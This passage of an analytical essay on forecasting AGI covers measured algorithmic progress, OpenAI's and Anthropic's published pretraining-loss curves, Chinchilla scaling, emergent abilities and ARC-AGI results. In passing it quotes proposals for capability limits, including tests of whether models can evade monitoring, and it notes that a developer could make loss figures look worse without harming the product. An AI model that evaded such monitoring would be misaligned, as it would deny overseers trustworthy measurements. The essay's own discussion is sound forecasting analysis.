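Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because of how AI companies probably measure their progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It estimates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it records a gain of 10²⁶ / (3×10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 scale. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected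 gain is 2.5-fold.

The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, not a thousandfold. If the 2025 algorithms already included Mixture of Experts, its growing benefit improves both years' algorithms and doesn't count as new progress. The measurement overstates progress only for the newest methods, and only by what they gain from one year's growth in compute.

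This argument about the method of measurement is persuasive, but a small correction can still matter when r is near 1. In logarithms, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold cuts measured algorithmic progress by 24%. An r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, changing the prediction from an explosion to a fizzle. An r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, still well above 1. The 24% comes from invented numbers, so it isn't an estimate of the true correction. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to work out the correction. Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, among other material, from METR's assessment.

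## Training loss as evidence of growing intelligence

Anthropic kept its estimates of algorithmic progress out of METR's assessment, but a month later, on 4 December 2026, it published the pretraining loss of its models since 2023. OpenAI had done the same on 22 November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, before any RL. Scaling laws relate compute to loss, so if loss also tracked intelligence, forecasters could use compute to predict intelligence.

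Critics object that the second connection is only a correlation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI scaling myths* (2024) that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, and that no such law predicts which abilities the model gains as its guesses improve. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022).

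The disputed argument that falling training loss shows growing intelligence assumes that more compute lowers loss, that lower loss raises benchmark scores, and that higher benchmark scores mean a model does real work better. Experiments support the first claim well, but the evidence for the other two is weaker.

### What the two companies published

To calculate loss, researchers take the probability a model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in a text. They then average the negative natural logs of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. This average is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39.

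In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), plotted the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 against their dates, using code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. He describes modern AI as mostly training a predictor on a very large body of data, with other methods "harnessing" the intelligence this produces. He wants developers to agree on limits for loss and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

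Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve. He also compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These figures are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply:

| Developer | Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
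| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

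The two companies' losses aren't comparable. Their scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. But within each company, the models with the lowest loss have the highest scores, so the overall pattern supports Pachocki.

GPT-4o and o3 don't fit this pattern. Their losses differ by 0.002, but their scores differ by 22 points, or about 19 months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the gain to RL, which happens after pretraining and so can't affect the pretraining loss. The gap doesn't seem to be a quirk of Anthropic's index, since Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar scores (143 and 147) on its own index.

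GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, which is another problem with using loss to measure intelligence. Kaplan points out that a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit, though he still calls it an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be. He argues that loss misses the effects of RL and would be easy to manipulate, because customers don't pay for low loss and a developer could make it look worse without harming the finished product. He also argues that a limit would push companies towards heavier RL, which he considers riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

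So neither company treats a falling loss as sufficient evidence of growing intelligence, and Anthropic published some of the best evidence against treating it that way. The critics' objection applies more strongly to Pachocki's position, because he treats prediction as the source of the intelligence and RL as a way of using it.

### From compute to loss

The best-known experiment on compute and loss is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Its DeepMind researchers trained over 400 language models, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text, and fitted this equation to the results:

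L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the original curve fitted it poorly. They also noticed that the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. Their corrected equation is:

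L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers in gives:

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute could make both the model and the dataset about 3.16 times as large. The two penalties would then fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss would fall by 0.053 to 1.921. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.035, to 1.886.

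More generally, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 50 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier training runs, a 50-fold increase takes about two and a half years.

This evidence is causal. The researchers chose the sizes themselves and kept the rest of the training method much the same, so no outside trend can explain why the loss fell. But the equation's constants apply only to one kind of model and one mixture of text. Better algorithms or better data can shift the whole curve, and the equation can't predict when those improvements will come.

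The two companies' charts don't test this link, because they plot loss against dates. Raschka says he would love to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's disclosures about compute suggest that the points would not fall on a clean line. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

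According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains this by saying that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If he is right, a forecast based on the size of the largest training run uses the wrong quantity, though slower growth in a company's total compute could still delay AGI.

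Anthropic's loss curve also helps test whether AI caused the acceleration that METR measured. nostalgebraist suggested that the acceleration came from Anthropic adopting large-scale RL later than OpenAI, but that wouldn't make pretraining improve faster. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between April and November 2026, counting the unreleased model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year. Late adoption of RL therefore can't fully explain the acceleration, although the faster fall could come from larger models, better data, or AI helping with the research.

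### From loss to benchmark scores

Researchers know much less about how loss affects benchmark scores, because most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models. A newer model usually has lower loss, but it has also had more RL, better training text and more time to think before answering. Any of these confounders could raise its scores.

Training data makes it especially hard to treat falling loss as evidence of growing intelligence. OpenAI measures loss on code, so if it trains a model on more code, the loss will fall and coding scores will probably rise, even if the model gets no better at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord also suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the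 test text was a small sample.

GPT-4o divides text into longer tokens than GPT-4 does. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it is, and some of the apparent lack of progress after GPT-4 would be due only to the longer tokens. GPT-4o and o3 divide text in the same way, so tokenization can't explain the contrast between them.

The passage of time creates a correlation even without any of these problems. Suppose loss falls steadily and scores rise steadily:

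loss = a − b × t

score = c + d × t

Solving the first equation for t and substituting the result into the second gives score = c + (d/b) × (a − loss). Plotting score against loss therefore gives a perfectly straight line, whatever caused either to change. The statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926, using the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95.

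Compute has the same problem as loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts benchmark scores from either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. When compute grows at a steady rate, the two inputs carry much the same information, so a good fit with compute doesn't show that compute caused the scores to improve.

One way around this is to test whether loss still helps to predict scores once the release date is known. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) did this for 19 reasoning models with public weights, which were released over 18 months and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model as it stands after pretraining). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

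Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in loss. Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the result hardly changed. That weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models.

The remaining half of the progress was associated with lower loss, which is evidence, but not proof, that pretraining matters. Release date is a crude proxy for everything else that changed, and developers who are good at pretraining may also be good at RL. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The result also doesn't separate progress that needs compute from progress that doesn't, because RL and longer thinking use compute too.

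OpenAI's capability scores have not closely tracked its pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Its capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. Before 2026, capabilities had improved with little change in loss. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from RL and other work after pretraining.

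The table above shows that the relationship between loss and capability is unstable. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.141 fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, and additional RL should have added more. The actual gain was 27.4 points. Saturated benchmarks may explain some of the shortfall, but a forecaster who had used the GPT-4.5 rate to convert loss into capability would have greatly overestimated the gain.

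This is partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model might need to follow a difficult argument to predict one token in a thousand. If the probability it gives those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, its loss on them falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 30 times as much between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and we can't tell from the average how much of that came from better reasoning and how much from, say, better guesses about variable names.

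Ivanov gives an extreme example of loss failing to reflect ability. A model that could never output the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

In controlled experiments for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same text and tested them before any RL. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training for longer. Loss is therefore a good guide to ability when the dataset is fixed and there is no RL. Frontier developers keep changing the data and adding RL, so loss predicts ability much less well in their models.

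### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Even a stable relationship between loss and scores would be hard to use if abilities appeared without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that many do. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

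Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right with probability p succeeds with probability p⁵. The model can improve smoothly at single digits while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps mostly disappeared.

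This is a strong objection to the claim that something sudden happens inside the model. It is less reassuring about what the model can do, because a lot of useful work is all-or-nothing. A program with one serious bug may be worthless. The effect also gets stronger as tasks get longer:

| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost 0% |
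| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9% has improved only slightly by that measure, but it can now do a 100-step job reliably. This assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes, though real agents often can. A forecaster who tracks single steps and one who tracks finished jobs could therefore disagree about whether the same model had made a leap.

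Partial credit doesn't remove every jump. Du and colleagues found that scores on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring rules. Pachocki's case for loss relies partly on such jumps, since a developer could take a sharp fall in loss as a sign that new abilities are coming before anyone has a test for them. The developer couldn't tell from the loss which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

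### From benchmark scores to real work

This link has the least evidence. OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by OpenAI employees than on METR's original suite, so a good score on clean, self-contained tasks can overstate how useful a model is at work.

An index can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that the ECI assumes a single number can describe each model's capability, like a chess player's rating. Suppose two models are equally good at mathematics, but one is much better at checking its own work. If the benchmarks contain a lot of mathematics and very little checking, the two models will get roughly the same score, even though the better checker would be far more useful to an employer who needs careful work.

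The index would still be useful despite a tie like this. Exam results can predict job performance well across a whole population, even though two students with equal results may do very differently in the same job. Models 50 points apart on the index surely differ in usefulness too.

Forecasting AGI also requires knowing what work a model can do, because definitions of AGI usually refer to the work people do. Nobody has established how index scores relate to that ability. A forecaster can extend the index to 2028 with some confidence and still have little idea whether a model with the projected score could replace a team of human researchers.

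### Experiments and successful predictions

One good reply to the charge that all this is correlation is that developers run experiments. In an ablation, researchers train two models that are identical except for one component, and compare them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a framework for choosing between pretraining options by how well each one scales, and an RL method whose gains follow a regular curve as training continues. A company that works this way knows more about what causes its progress than its public charts show. Outside the companies, Whitfill and colleagues' test on families of models with fixed algorithms is a modest version of this kind of experiment.

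Ablations compare options available today, mostly in small models, and measure them by loss or benchmark scores. They are good evidence that a particular change lowers loss or raises a score, but they can't show that a higher score means better work outside the test. That inference is the weakest part of the argument. Most of the results are also secret, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts of them.

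The other reply is that correct predictions made in advance are much stronger evidence than correlations found after the fact. The best example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Before training had finished, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The second forecast mostly held up too, and either could easily have been wrong.

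Even in OpenAI's own report, however, loss was much easier to predict than individual abilities. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest programming problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a reasoning task where models had been getting worse as they grew, GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

A forecaster can use loss or compute to predict when AGI will arrive without knowing whether either one causes capability to grow, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. This works only if their relationship to capability stays as it has been. Someone who asks how much later AGI would arrive if compute grew more slowly does need to know the cause. For that question, the Chinchilla experiments are solid evidence about loss, Ivanov's regression is suggestive evidence about benchmark scores, and there is almost no evidence about real work.

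Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A developer could make such a forecast more informative by stating, before training a model, which abilities it expects the model to have at a specific loss. OpenAI did something similar for programming problems while GPT-4 was still in training, and its unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732, would have been a good opportunity to do the same for research.

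## The ARC-AGI tests and whether scale is enough

Sceptics about scaling have also predicted which abilities bigger models would still lack. The best-known attempt is the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, which people find fairly easy. Leading models scored close to zero on the second version in early 2025 and on the third in early 2026. By November 2026 one model had scored above 95% on both, though the third required a test setup adapted to that model. But developers changed much more than the amount of compute in the meantime, so the scores don't show that scale was enough.

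### The argument for scale

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the classic case for relying on compute in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. For decades, researchers working on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more compute eventually worked better. Sutton singled out search and learning, because both keep improving as compute grows.

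Genewein and colleagues explain why the lesson might apply to intelligence as a whole. Planning is a search through possible futures, and learning is a search through possible models of the world, so more compute allows more of both. Search and learning also help each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by searching for good moves in games against itself, training its network on what the search found, and then searching again with the improved network.

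Scaling has also passed many of the limits predicted for it. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points out that GPT-4 did things critics had said neural networks could not do, and sees no reason why there would be a hard limit between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

Patel also argues from biology that evolution may have produced human intelligence largely by scaling up a design that already worked. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain of its size.

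Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so checking every possibility takes about 30 times as much compute for each further move ahead. Strong programs succeed because they have good ways of choosing which moves to examine. Sutton's lesson is therefore useful advice about which methods to back, but it can't show that today's methods lead to general intelligence.

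### The objection from slow learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, thinks people who believe scale is enough are measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a developer with enough training data can give a model almost any particular skill without making it more intelligent. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he credits falling computing costs with most of deep learning's breakthroughs in the 2010s, but thinks the focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skills and intelligence.

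The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025, puts a number on the inefficiency. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself to reach the game's top league, after first learning from human games. The post's author deliberately overestimates how much people practise, assuming 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years:

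60,000 / 23 ≈ 2,600

So people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. The author doubts that more data can make up for this, because some skills, such as therapy, are rarely recorded, and others change before anyone could collect enough examples. Some top players think they learned to beat AlphaStar by facing it repeatedly, while AlphaStar had stopped learning. The author put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

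But this calculation compares all of AlphaStar's training with only part of a person's. A new player already has a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience with objects, plans and opponents. A large model's training may be more like evolution, a very wasteful process that can still produce something that learns quickly. To find out whether a finished model learns quickly, researchers have to give it a new task and measure how much experience it needs to learn it.

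Neural networks can also learn from less data than developers usually give them. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between Tsvi and Abram, Abram cites the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Some of these models have matched GPT-2. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, but the result suggests that neural networks don't inherently need such large amounts of data.

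### Running out of text

Slow learning is a bigger problem if the data run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Patel's sceptic expected the shortage to be severe. The sceptic assumed that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training. With the earlier formula for training compute (6 × N × D) and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens would be:

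D = √(10³⁵ × 20 / 6) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens

The large text collections that Genewein and colleagues mention contain up to three trillion tokens, about 200,000 times too few.

Believers reply that models can generate their own data. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, RL can reward that attempt, and the success rate rises until the model is ready for harder problems. Abram describes this as raising a ceiling. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written a lot about. Training on human ratings raises the ceiling to what people can recognise as good, and RL on problems a computer can check raises it further.

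The sceptic's estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP has turned out to be far too high. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. No known training run comes close to 10³⁵ FLOP, and a run a hundred times as large as Grok 4's would still be two million times too small. The sceptic had extended the trend in pretraining, and RL and other methods probably made up much of the difference. The result is embarrassing for the sceptic, but it also counts against believers who thought more text and bigger models would be enough.

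Generated data has limits too, because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse. Developers therefore need a way to pick out the good answers, which is easy for a proof but hard for a business plan. RL also uses a lot of compute. The forum post cites a calculation by Toby Ord that scaling RL up by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If that is roughly right, further gains from RL will have to come mainly from using compute more efficiently.

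### Coloured grids

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In a simple case, the rule might be that objects fall. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and each has its own rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help. Chollet wanted to isolate the ability to reason about something unfamiliar.

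Scale did little for this ability at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score on the original test, ARC-AGI-1, stayed around 34%. Then, in late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on that test at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% with about a hundred times as much spending per puzzle.

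ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and requires test-takers to combine several rules or work out what a symbol means. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. At least two ordinary people solved every puzzle, although about a quarter of human attempts failed. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to distinguish from noise. Scores then rose quickly:

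| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |

The Claude figure comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The GPT-6.2 Astra figure is also ARC Prize's, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The latest competition result comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Competition entries and commercial models face different hidden puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little.

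Some of the rise in scores may come from practice on similar puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a version of Google's Gemini 3 that referred to colours by the numbers ARC uses, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its numbering. They infer that its training included a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. A high score would then reflect learning from large amounts of data, which Chollet wanted to exclude. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell how much such training had helped, or whether anyone had done it on purpose.

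### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games that are harder to prepare for. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover how they behave before planning a route. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities the games require: exploring, working out how a new environment behaves, identifying a goal and planning.

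Scores depend on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that matched people on only the first level of every five-level game would have scored 6.7%, so the leading models had made very little progress.

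OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than six months later. Its score depended heavily on how the test setup handled memory. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
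| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reports the 7.8% for Sol, and the Hacker News commenter intenex quotes the 30% estimate from a published scorecard. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Mowshowitz's post gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup.

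The standard setup is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But the adapted setup allows a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. It also contains no hints about the games, unlike some software researchers had built for earlier models. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

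GPT-6 Astra needed, on average, about half as many actions per level as the median person who completed the level, and it beat that person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication, so these figures may have changed slightly.

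This result is the best available answer to the argument from AlphaStar. However much experience went into training Astra, the finished model learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people needed. The result also weakens LeCun's claim that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, at least for small worlds like these, because Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next, in a shorthand it had made up.

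The finding covers only one kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, and the typical human attempt lasted seven minutes. Such games can't show whether a model could keep adapting for a month to an opponent who is adapting too, as StarCraft players do. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of continual learning among unsolved research problems.

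### How much of the gain came from compute

The adapted setup allows a rare comparison using the same model. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when ARC Prize changed the setup, and the run cost a third less. So the extra 36 points didn't come from a larger model or more spending on the test. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup.

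A better setup can't explain the whole gain, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored only about 30% with similar help. Most of the remaining gain must come from differences between the models, and outsiders can't separate the causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell unusually fast in 2026, so better pretraining may well have contributed, perhaps using more compute. A proper test of scale would run ARC-AGI-3 on models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, like the Llama and Qwen families that Whitfill and colleagues used.

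Results on ARC-AGI-1 give direct evidence that size isn't the only route to higher scores. Chollet and colleagues' 2026 report describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% with 7 million parameters, while GPT-3 is 25,000 times as large. Another network, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20%. It started from scratch on each puzzle and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card.

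A believer in scale can fairly answer that these networks only solve puzzles, while Astra also writes software and fills in tax forms. But if a network that can't read a sentence gets almost half the puzzles right, a high score is weak evidence of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and Epoch AI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

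Making base models bigger raised ARC-AGI-1 scores only a little, and the large gains came after developers added reasoning at run time, RL and better memory. All of these additions use compute, and some probably work only in a model that is already large. The results therefore best fit a middle position, in which compute may have been necessary for Astra's general ability but not enough.

### What experts expected, and who changed their minds

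In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind still describe a "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining and fine-tuning are insufficient, even with reasoning at run time and the use of tools. They think AGI will also need abilities such as continual learning and better working memory, but that these may be added to today's methods fairly smoothly, without a completely new approach.

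The two opinions concern different methods, because "current approaches" had changed by 2026. A respondent who doubted the methods of early 2025 could be right even if AGI arrives in 2027, as long as developers add something important first. Someone who thinks scale is enough could count the same addition as more scaling, particularly if it uses a lot of compute. The survey result is therefore a poor guide to dates. Going from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 required new methods as well as compute, but took only 18 months.

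Chollet has partly changed his position. In a talk summarised in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovations belonged to science fiction. intenex quotes him as saying, after Astra's release, that progress on the test had come about twice as fast as he expected. That concession is about speed, and his claim about pretraining could still be right, because ARC Prize reported in March that base models without run-time reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

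Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the model's shorthand notes vindicate his view that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. He denies that the score proves AGI, expects Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks and wants to know how robust the ability is. But Astra seems to have developed its notation during the games, so even if Marcus is right that AI needs symbolic models, he may be wrong that engineers have to build them in.

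Patel and Abram have changed their views more. In 2023, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and now expects AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Abram had already changed position after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, because the release showed that the leading companies could switch methods when an old one stopped producing gains.

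In November 2025, by contrast, the AlphaStar argument's author cut the estimated chance of AGI before the end of 2034 to well under one in 5,000. One reason was that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. That is no longer true. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The author's point about learning continuously on the job has held up better, and neither the puzzles nor the games test that kind of learning.

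## Google DeepMind's attempt to separate AGI from ASI

Learning an unfamiliar game quickly may indicate general intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a system is nearer to AGI or ASI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues try to describe both well enough to discuss how AI might get from one to the other. They place the two far enough apart that they are hard to confuse. But they also argue that a developer might get from AGI to ASI just by running more and faster copies of the same system. If they are right, forecasting ASI mostly means forecasting AGI and adding a few years of compute growth.

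### One median person, or thousands of experts

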